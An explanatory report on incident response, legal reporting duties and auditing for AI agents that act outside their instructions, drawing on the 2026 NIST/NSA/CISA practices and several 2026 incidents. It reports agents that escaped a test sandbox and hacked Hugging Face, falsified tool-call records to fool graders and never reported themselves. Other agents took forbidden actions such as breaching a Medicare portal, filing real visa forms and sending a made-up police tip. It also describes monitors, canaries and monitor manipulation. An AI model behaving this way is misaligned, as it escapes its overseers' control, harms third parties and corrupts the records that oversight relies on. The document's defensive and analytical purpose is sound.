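The frameworks so far were written for AI or computer security in general. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary key practices specifically for agents that act outside their instructions. The document's title refers to "super intelligence", and its text to "SI agents". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence".

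CISA, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, aims the guidance mainly at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly before release and with reduced safeguards. The practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents, so the purchasing agent's operator is at best a secondary reader.

The central term is *control incident*. As National Law Review reproduces the definition, an event has to meet four conditions:

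- one or more agents took significant actions;
- the actions were "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversarial source had directed them;
- they compromised policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit;
- the operator had imposed those measures to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

The 14:02 email probably meets all four conditions. The buyer asked for quotes on cartons and didn't ask anyone to send a price list, and the supplier's message contained no hidden instruction. PUR-07 is an explicit policy that limits the task. "Significant" is the least certain condition, but the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised communications with external parties and unauthorised financial transactions, and the 14:02 email contained 212 customer names.

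A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a gate had stopped the email, the attempt would be a good candidate for a near miss. A draft order in the wrong folder would not, because it is hard to see what control incident it could lead to.

Including implicit policies makes sense, because no operator can write down everything an agent must not do. The laboratory in Cincinnati, for instance, had no general rule on installing software. But implicit policies make reports harder to check. It is easier for two people to agree that an address isn't on a list than to agree on what an operator would have wanted in a case it hadn't considered. A report on the breach of an implicit policy should therefore include what the policy was supposed to be and what in the instructions or the situation implied it.

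### Instructed actions

The agencies treat an action as instructed if it results from prompt injection or from a backdoor intentionally planted in the model. Such actions are not in themselves control incidents, though they may well be ordinary cybersecurity incidents. Excluding them is useful because a count that included every agent an attacker had fooled would be a poor measure of how often agents go wrong on their own.

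The definition would make a poor trigger for reports, though, because the operator may not know for days whether an attacker was involved. It works better as a category that an investigator assigns later. The initial report would list the cause as unknown, and a follow-up would classify the event as a control incident, a cybersecurity incident or both, since the agencies accept that the two can overlap. For example, an agent that breaks into another company's system without instructions causes a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company.

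The Cincinnati case is harder to classify. The agent took the word "continué" as an order to install software. The head of the lab had not told it to install anything, so the installation looks uninstructed, but the agent would describe an instruction in its reasoning. An investigator should go by what the person wrote rather than what the agent took it to mean. Otherwise an agent could make any control incident count as an instructed action by misreading a message.

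Suppose a buyer had told the purchasing agent to email the sister company despite PUR-07. The buyer works for the operator but may have no authority to waive the rule. If "the operator" includes every employee, the email was instructed and isn't a control incident. If it includes only those who can change the policy, the email was uninstructed, even though the agent did as it was told. Neither reading is obviously wrong, and a company should choose one before it has to classify a real case.

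### Detection, evidence and recovery

The ten practices fall into five stages, with two each for preparing, detecting and responding, one for recovering and three for reporting. In the preparation stage, operators should limit an agent's access to what its task requires and design controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

For detection, the operator first defines the security boundary and scope of action for each agent. It then monitors four layers:

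- the model, including its reasoning and outputs;
- the *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools;
- the host, the machine on which this software runs;
- the network.

The operator should also place *canaries*, decoys that an agent within its limits should never touch. An example is a fake supplier record outside the purchasing agent's permitted folders. Any access to it would be a strong sign of a violation, and it would raise few of the false alarms that troubled the invented company with its 1,070 reports. A canary can't detect the 14:02 email, though, because the agent was allowed to access the price list.

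The agencies say that agents must not be able to reach the monitors or the logs, and that operators should test their monitors by attacking them. Operators should also treat any text a monitor reads as a possible attempt to manipulate the monitor. According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity by the agent.

The list of evidence to preserve is longer than in SP 800-61. It includes model weights, training checkpoints, the agent's runtime environment, sandbox and network logs, and any actions and tool calls that a control rejected. Logs should have timestamps, resist tampering, and contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's trajectory, tool calls and reasoning.

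If the purchasing agent had tried three unlisted addresses before finding one that the gate let through, the three rejected calls would be the most informative lines in the log. Rejected calls are easy to overlook because nothing happens as a result. A developer can preserve model weights, but a company that rents a proprietary model can only record its exact version and ask the provider to keep that version available.

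Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check them, presumably because closely related models may share blind spots. The Cincinnati laboratory's oversight agent came from a different family and still missed most of the damage, so a second model cannot replace the human check. National Law Review's summary of the practices mentions no role for the agent under investigation in writing the report on its own conduct.

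Before restarting an agent, the operator should replay the incident to confirm that the new controls would have caught it, document the restart decision and the remaining risk, and prepare an after-action report. For incidents during training, the agencies add "training-safe recovery", which means the repair must not reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Yang and colleagues raised a similar worry about training agents on the verdicts of their detector for unfaithful work reports.

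### Reporting to others

Under the first of the three reporting practices, the operator should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties used only as a step toward the final target. It should give their response teams timelines and transcripts, and share lessons with model developers and infrastructure providers. A transcript can contain other people's data, so the operator would have to redact it as it would a report for a public database.

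The second concerns reporting to government. Legal duties come first, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. The agencies also invite operators to voluntarily share control incidents and near misses with two centres, one at NIST and one at the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems were compromised.

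This advice is useful because a conventional breach report on the 14:02 email would cover the leaked names but leave out the shortened rule. However, an operator under time pressure might paste in the agent's explanation. If so, the operator should label it as the agent's and add the result of any test that supports or contradicts it.

The third practice is to inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

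These practices are voluntary, and the document states that it is not legal guidance. The National Law Review article still predicts that the document will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. The prediction is plausible, though it comes from lawyers whose firm would advise on such matters. The article also notes that preserving weights, reasoning and rejected calls may conflict with a company's data-deletion rules, and recommends resolving the conflict before an incident. Because the practices don't address legal privilege, the article suggests having a lawyer direct investigations where appropriate. A company that applied this advice too broadly could end up with reports that its own engineers aren't allowed to read.

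### Identity records and affected outsiders

The most detailed criticism is *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga. Mitiga sells threat detection and incident response for cloud systems, and companies that accepted the piece's argument would need more of roughly those services.

One complaint is that the four monitored layers leave out identity. An agent in a company typically acts through accounts, permissions and access tokens, and the systems that issue and check these keep their own logs. TechRadar's writer calls these logs independent evidence because the agent doesn't write them.

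This point is good regardless of who makes it. If the purchasing agent had sent the price list from the buyer's account, only the identity system's log would show that the session used a token issued to the agent. But the omission may be smaller than the article suggests. The practices include revoking credentials that an agent accessed, and ExecutiveGov notes that the document refers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. An operator can add identity as a fifth layer.

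The other complaint is that the guidance has little advice for organisations that are harmed by an agent but have none of their own to monitor, although it tells the operator to notify them. By the article's count, about half of the roughly 30 events that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of the affected organisations was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

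Companies often keep the relevant logs for only 90 days, but in one cited case the developer took about four months to confirm a breach. By then, an affected company may have deleted its only independent record. Under the NIST guidance, an operator revokes the credentials it controls, so tokens that an agent obtained in another organisation's system remain valid until that organisation finds and cancels them.

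The TechRadar article recommends that companies keep these logs for longer, put notification terms in contracts with agent vendors, and treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. The contract terms would help only the vendors' customers. The sister company that received the price list has no contract with the purchasing agent's vendor or operator, so it would have to rely on the operator's goodwill or on the law. It may be unfair to expect a document on training and evaluation to close this gap, but outsiders often hold the best evidence of what an agent's action did.

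### Gaps and plans in IR 8621

NIST acknowledges that much is missing. In November 2026 it published IR 8621, a report on a workshop it had held in May with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the problems they raised, several of which affect the content of an incident report directly:

| Gap | What it would mean for the purchasing agent |
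|---|---|
| Ordinary security monitoring may not capture prompt injection or unauthorised actions by agents | The network looks normal at 14:02 |
| Isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services | Suspending email leaves its access to the supplier database |
| The same conditions can produce different outputs | A rerun of the task may not reproduce the email |
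| Vendors may control the technical records | The operator has to ask the model's provider for them |

Participants recommended recording the model's reasoning, managing agents' accounts and permissions more strictly, and making work traceable when it passes between agents. They also wanted contracts to specify in advance who must notify whom, who may audit, and what evidence each vendor will supply.

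Another recommendation was to use common formats for documenting and reporting incidents. At the workshop, Sean McGregor, who founded a public database of AI incidents, had listed "common data fields" among the next steps for NIST. The case for them is strong because none of the four existing formats has a field for the rule an agent broke. But participants also noted that keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators can conflict with protecting the sensitive information in them. The designers of a common format would have to decide which fields hold such content and who may see them, which is likely to be harder than agreeing on field names.

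MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A "possible" Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to examine its guidance on information sharing and on logging, including records of provenance and forensic evidence.

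The purchasing agent's violation would belong in Part B, the less certain of the two. No attacker was involved, and the agent was already in use, so neither Part A nor guidance for training and evaluation fits it well. The order of work reflects where NIST's existing guidance is strongest. Nelson's (2026) slides for the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, list three roles that AI can play in an incident: victim, deceiver, and force multiplier for an attacker or a defender. An authorised agent that breaks its operator's rule has none of these roles. Raunak and Cihon proposed a separate workstream on misuse and malfunction, but it would focus on harm, particularly to national security and public safety, and could easily exclude a forbidden email that bounced.

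MeriTalk reports no deadlines for any of these documents. A company that signs a contract for agents in the meantime should ask the vendor for what participants found missing, starting with a right to the run logs and a fixed period for notification.

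## How the incidents of 2026 came to light and who had to be told

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into computer systems, filed government forms and contacted the police, although nobody had asked them to. Four of these cases show who noticed, how long that took and who heard about it. As far as the published accounts show, no agent in these four cases reported itself to a human.

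### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that should have had no internet access. Agents got out, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test would score them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, did the study with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

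Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff had already had three warnings by then, and a fourth followed two days later. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

| Date | Warning | Response |
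|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent use a message board and saw forbidden internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
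| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That description seems fair for the first two warnings. Staff did act on 5 July, but OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

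OpenAI informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the link and nine days after the first break-in. Two independent records helped establish the link. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced, among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

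OpenAI's internal record was large but not entirely reliable. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and found at least 96 in which an agent had falsified part of the record of its tool calls, apparently only in small tests. But OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's refers only to training runs, which that part of its report is mainly about.

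METR also looked for agents that had tried to alert a human to the hacking or cheating, and found none. Only three to six agents, less than 0.5%, considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it ("We can notify? No user," one wrote). Some posted on the message board instead, including one that called for urgent containment after it saw a private key.

A reporting tool might have helped the few agents that saw no way to report, but probably not the hundreds that never considered it. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, so the team could have missed some cases.

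### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. When the agent couldn't get some of the data, it found a way into the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time.

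According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August during a review of billions of past agent runs. So a record had existed for more than seven weeks, but nobody had searched it.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30-day gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent the email to a public address for security tips. Staff checked that address once a day and first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

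The email called the matter a "security vulnerability". It did explain that an OpenAI model had got in, but the term resembles the euphemisms that agents use in their own reports. Someone skimming the inbox could have mistaken the email for an ordinary tip about a weakness in the portal.

Australia's government complained of an 84-day delay, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June to 10 September. That count mixes time zones, because 18 June is the American date of the breach and 10 September is the Australian date of the email. In Australian time, the delay was just under 83 days. One day hardly matters here, but the same mistake could change whether a company is found to have met a 24-hour deadline.

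OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). On 16 September it had published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six example reports, none of which covered this case. The framework has a "Slow Track" for cases that affect third parties. Giving the third party time to fix a weakness is a good reason to delay publication, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited a month to tell the third party.

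### Visa applications and a police tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete US visa applications. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It did this in May and again in August, so apparently nobody acted on the first applications in time to prevent the later ones. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

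Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. TechRadar gives a delay of 72 days, which runs to 28 September and so measures the time to detection. The police heard about it after at least 75 days. The 84 days in the Medicare case ran to notification, so setting the two published figures side by side makes Anthropic look faster than it was. The table puts them on the same basis:

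| Case | Until the developer knew | Until it told the organisation affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 53 days | 83 days |
| Police tip | 72 days | At least 75 days |

In all three cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what its agent had done. A legal deadline that starts at discovery can't shorten that part. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within 15 days of discovering it, Services Australia would still have waited 68 days.

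Searching old records more can shorten the delay before an incident is discovered. Inquirer's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports that the OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and that the review found three more break-ins. OpenAI's disclosure helped uncover incidents at a competitor, which is a good argument for disclosing early.

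### What the law required

The main laws on AI incidents apply to developers of powerful models or to providers of AI for sensitive uses, so they probably wouldn't cover the purchasing agent's operator.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | For example, a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the developer learns that its model was involved |
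| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; two for disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours |
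| White House demand, October 2026 | "Incidents" involving a developer's models | Immediately |

Article 73 would not have applied to any of the four cases. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the cases involved general-purpose models under test.

It is unclear whether Article 55 of the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in arguably caused none of these. The European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but its guidance isn't binding.

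OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so the EU's first test of these rules may concern what a report contains as well as whether one was required. The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets a stricter deadline of five days. If that period began on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July.

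The United States has no general federal duty of this kind, but it has narrower ones. According to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people of breaches that expose certain types of personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when these incidents happened. State breach laws are more likely to apply to the purchasing agent's operator, though a list of customer names may not contain the types of data they protect.

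After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House demanded, through a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, that developers disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly. Hoefer reports that the task force then put an official in charge of designing a process for this. Until that process exists, developers can't easily tell which events count as incidents. The voluntary NIST key practices define their terms more carefully.

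### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

Californian officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The definition in SB 53 suggests why. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
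- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

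The first and third don't apply because nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far too small for the second. The fourth comes closest because agents got around OpenAI's controls and some falsified records. But METR found that they were trying to fool the test's automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be hiding from people, so it is debatable whether they deceived the developer. The fourth also requires the incident to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A critic could reasonably argue that it did, because hundreds of agents had coordinated an attack on another company without instructions. The officials' conclusion is still a defensible reading of a law that depends so heavily on deaths, injuries and enormous losses.

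Shorter deadlines would not change this result. The RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law cut the deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta note that both laws use essentially the same definition as California's, and that no breakout so far has clearly met it.

### If nobody reads the report

Deadlines like these typically start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it. The purchasing agent filed its report at 14:08 on Monday 14 September. Suppose nobody opened it until 9:00 the following Monday, and a law gave the company 72 hours from when it became aware of the incident. The deadline would have passed on Thursday 17 September if the company became aware when the agent filed the report, but would fall on Thursday 24 September if it became aware when somebody read it.

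The company was aware of the incident once the agent filed its report, even if nobody had read it. The company had set up the reporting channel, instructed the agent to use it and decided who would check it. If unread reports didn't count, a company could gain time by checking them less often. The government counted the 84 days up to the date OpenAI sent the Medicare email, although staff didn't read it until the next day. If a message can count as notice when it reaches a government agency's public inbox, a company will struggle to argue that a message in its own incident system doesn't count.

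An agent's report did not by itself make the company "aware" of an incident. "Aware" and "discover" ordinarily describe what people know, and an agent isn't an employee whose knowledge the law might attribute to the company. Its report is also an unverified claim. If every true report started a 72-hour clock on filing, the company in the earlier example would have to check all 1,070 of its reports within three days to find the 80 true ones, and the easiest solution would be to switch off the agents' ability to report.

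The first answer may also be too broad. If an unread file is enough to make a company aware of a breach, OpenAI was arguably aware of the Medicare breach on the day it happened, because it had a record of the run. A supporter could reply that someone has to search and interpret a log, while an incident report is addressed to the company and names the broken rule. That difference is real, but it depends on the agent writing a clear report, because a euphemistic one would need almost as much interpretation as the log.

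The best compromise seems to be to start the reporting clock when a reasonable review process would have read the report and confirmed it. European guidance on data breaches takes a similar approach. It treats a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach occurred, but also expects it to have measures for finding out promptly. Under OpenAI's new rules, the most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A company with such a rule could hardly claim to have been unaware for a week. But a company could delay the start of the clock by setting itself slow review deadlines, so the law would need to set a minimum standard.

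Members of the US Congress have asked Anthropic similar questions about its July cases. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether anyone noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone collected network logs, and who had to review them. If nobody had to review the logs, a company could remain unaware of an incident indefinitely.

In the Hugging Face case, people did read the alerts, which raises a different problem. Staff knew on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. If any employee's knowledge counts, OpenAI was aware of the server misuse weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, though not of the break-in itself. It learned of Hugging Face's disclosure by 17 July and of its own agents' likely role on 20 July, the date that matters under the EU code.

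An operator can prepare for either answer by recording when the agent filed the report, when the system delivered it, when a person first opened it, and when somebody confirmed the violation. The example report includes only the filing time. Until the law is clearer, an operator would be prudent to work to the earliest possible deadline for severe violations, and to send an incomplete report if necessary.

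### Proposals for reform

GovAI recommends seven changes to the reporting rules, including making companies report near misses. The server compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July would probably have qualified. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even three days' notice is probably too short for a regulator to prevent anything, so the main benefit would be to let other developers learn from the event.

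GovAI also wants the rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use. This seems essential, since all four cases happened during tests, two of them with models that OpenAI used only internally. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken in, but only matching credentials connected the attack to OpenAI.

Two recommendations call for independent investigations of sufficiently serious events after they are reported, and for plans to fix the failures, with checks that companies carry them out. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR didn't have all of this access at OpenAI. It couldn't run the main model involved, its study didn't cover how OpenAI handled the incident, and OpenAI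 could redact non-public information. METR still credits OpenAI with sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, so a legal right of access might matter most with a less cooperative company.

The sixth proposal is to test *safe harbours*, arrangements that protect companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer explains the problem they address: a frank report can show exactly what a company knew and when, which is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A safe harbour might have shortened the 30 days that OpenAI spent checking the Medicare facts, but not the 53 days before it discovered the breach. It would also have to be narrow, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for serious harm just by reporting it. (The seventh proposal, on which data developers must preserve, matters mostly to investigators and auditors.)

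*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for incident reporting in New York to cover the whole supply chain, not just developers, because the developer of an open-weight model often can't see what other people's agents do with it. The paper also argues that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of an agent's risk, and that the agent's autonomy, tools and setting would be better criteria.

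Rules like these could cover the purchasing agent's operator, but they would need a severity threshold so that the state didn't receive a report on every misdirected email.

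## What a report is worth to an auditor

A regulator, a customer or a court may eventually want to rely on the report of the 14:02 email, and somebody independent should check it first. That auditor has four questions:

- Did the violation happen as the report describes?
- Is anything missing, such as a second email?
- Has anybody changed the records since?
- Did the company respond adequately?

The agent's own account can't settle any of the auditor's questions, because the agent may have been mistaken or misleading. The auditor should treat the account as a claim to test, but it is still useful because it shows where to start.

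### The agent's account as a claim

In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released its Logging Reference Architecture, guidance for federal agencies on collecting and using logs. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. It advises agencies to preserve the link between each output and the original record, so that somebody can review, reproduce or challenge the result. CISA wrote this about AI that helps security teams analyse logs, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's account of its own violation, which a model also produced from earlier records.

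An auditor can confirm from the log that the agent wrote "I assumed the supplier's approval covered its sister company" but still doubt that this assumption is why it sent the email.

Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *RIDAR*, turned a similar principle into rules for reaching a verdict. Their system looks for breaches of research integrity, such as invented results, by agents that do scientific research. One model reads the record of a run and proposes violations, and a model from a different developer checks each proposal. Four of the rules would suit an auditor of incident reports:

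- Only the record of the run is evidence of what happened.
- What an agent admitted in its reasoning is "evidence, not a defense". If the agent then left the problem out of its final report, the finding stands.
- Disclosure in the final report narrows a finding but doesn't excuse a claim that still goes too far.
- The checker judges an action by the purpose the agent stated when it began, not by how the agent described it later.

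In one case, an agent that classified photographs of plant diseases reported that its core models had appeared in more than 90% of 40 repeated trials. Only the record showed that one model had appeared in 38 trials and two others in 25 and 22, and that the agent had added a fourth model without ever including it in the trials.

On 60 runs labelled by human experts, the system found 83% of the violations, so an auditor who relied on it alone would miss about one in six. It was correct in 87% of its findings. In another 300 runs, 58% of its findings were misdescribed work or overstated claims, so it is sensible to check the agent's own account for problems.

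Siow and colleagues count a step as fabricated if the agent claims to have taken it but no record shows it. That is reasonable in their experiments, where they recorded each run in an isolated environment. It would be unfair to an agent whose company keeps incomplete logs, because a claim such as "I checked the supplier list first" could be true even if no log entry shows the check.

### What the account adds

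No monitor raised an alert about the 14:02 email. Without the agent's report, nobody would have had a reason to open entry 88213 in the mail log, and the auditor would have had to find it among the company's other messages. The report led to the entry within six minutes of the violation, and it would have been just as useful for finding the entry if the agent's explanation had been wrong.

An auditor can use the agent's explanation to decide what to test, in this case the supplier's message and the shortened rule. Because the account is fixed once written, the auditor can also compare it with the log. A mismatch is a reason to examine more of that agent's runs, including those in which it reported nothing unusual.

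An auditor should, however, learn very little from a final report that mentions no violation. Suppose that 1% of runs contain a violation and that agents disclose a quarter of their violations, roughly the rate estimated earlier for *Unfinished-Bench*. A report that mentions none then lowers the probability of a violation only from 1% to about 0.75%.

An admission is stronger evidence, but its strength depends on how often agents confess to things they didn't do. If agents falsely admit a violation in one clean run in 1,000, about 72% of their admissions are true, but that drops to about 20% if they do so in one clean run in 100. Human admissions are persuasive partly because people rarely confess to something that will hurt them. This applies less to a model, because developers can train it to confess and may make it confess too readily.

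### Making the claim checkable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists what an auditor has to specify before opening any log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" can't be audited because it specifies none of these.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim of full compliance. The records *contradict* the claim if they establish that even one action broke the policy, even if half the logs are missing. They *support* it only if they cover every action in the period and every action complied. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

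Zhao gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface, and the mail gateway shows that the email went out. But the log of the server that issues permissions contains no approval for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, this email contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the verdict is undecidable because the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving data.

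Under Zhao's rules, the claim "I checked the supplier list first" would be undecidable if the log had gaps. This seems fairer than calling the claim fabricated, but it gives a company with poor logs an advantage, because fewer of its agents' claims can be contradicted. An auditor should therefore report the number of undecidable claims as well as the contradictions.

### Auditing the 14:02 email

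For the purchasing agent, the auditor might test this claim: "Between 13:40 and 14:08 on 14 September, the agent sent exactly one email that broke PUR-07, version 3." The main records are the agent's run log and the mail server's log, which the agent can't change. The audit could go as follows:

1. Open the mail server's entry for the email and compare it with the mail call in the run log. The recipient, time and attachment should match. If both systems store a hash of the attachment, the auditor can confirm that it was the same file and not just a file with the same name.
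2. Check the address against the supplier list dated 06:00, which was in force at the time, and search the approval system for an exception.
3. List every message that the mail server received from the agent's account in the period, and look for each one in the run log.
4. List every mail call in the run log, and look for each one on the mail server.
5. Find out whether the mail server's log has gaps and whether all outgoing mail has to pass through this server.
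6. Look for other ways the price list could have left the company. The agent could use the file store, so the auditor should check whether it created a link to share the file.

In the example, the server has one message from the agent's account, and it matches the run log. These records support the claim for email, but somebody still has to check the file store's log to verify it for shared links.

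If the records had disagreed, the pattern would have suggested where to look next:

| Email in the agent's report? | In the run log? | In the mail server's log? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The email went out as reported |
| No | Yes | Yes | The agent left it out or did not recognise it as a violation |
| No | No | Yes | The run log is incomplete, or somebody else used the account |
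| Yes | Yes | No | The email never left, or it took another route |
| Yes | No | No | The admission is false, or both logs have gaps |

An auditor with only the agent's report and run log could not detect the third case. Zhao argues that a claim of complete logging therefore needs an independent record that every relevant action must reach. But comparing the three records can't reveal an email that is missing from all of them.

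The auditor also needs to check the claims about the company's response in the same way. According to the report, the company suspended mail access at 14:07, so the mail server should have no messages from the account after that time. The sister company's clerk said the file was gone, but only that company's records could confirm it.

An auditor needs both records and judgement to decide whether the response was adequate. The company saved the logs and suspended the agent's access within five minutes of the email. But nobody contacted the recipient until the next morning, although the recipient was a stranger who had 212 customer names and was the only person who could delete them from the inbox. An auditor could fairly call that slow. The auditor should also check the corrective action on the software that had shortened the rule.

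### How a hash chain works

So far the auditor has assumed that nobody edited the logs after 14:08. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, computes each hash as *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, content), where *H* is the hash function, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash, and *n* and content are the current entry's number and content.

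Here are three entries from the purchasing agent's run. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters.

| Number | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, opened the price list | 0000 | 7a3f |
| 2 | 14:02, sent it to an unlisted address | 7a3f | c91b |
| 3 | 14:05, reloaded PUR-07 | c91b | 40de |

Suppose somebody later changes entry 2 to "sent it to an approved supplier".

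1. The auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 5d08, which doesn't match the stored c91b.
2. To hide this, the editor replaces c91b with 5d08. Entry 3 still has c91b as its previous hash, so the link is broken.
3. The editor corrects the link in entry 3, which changes that entry's own hash from 40de to e277.
4. The three entries are now consistent again. But if somebody outside the company has kept the original final hash, 40de, the auditor can see that the log has changed.

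The outside copy is essential because anyone with full control of the log can recompute the whole chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens the work of AI agents designing genomes, acknowledges this limit in its own log. It also describes a simpler way to tamper with a log, which is to delete entries from the end. Entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain without entry 3, so an auditor could not detect the deletion without an outside record of the final hash or the number of entries.

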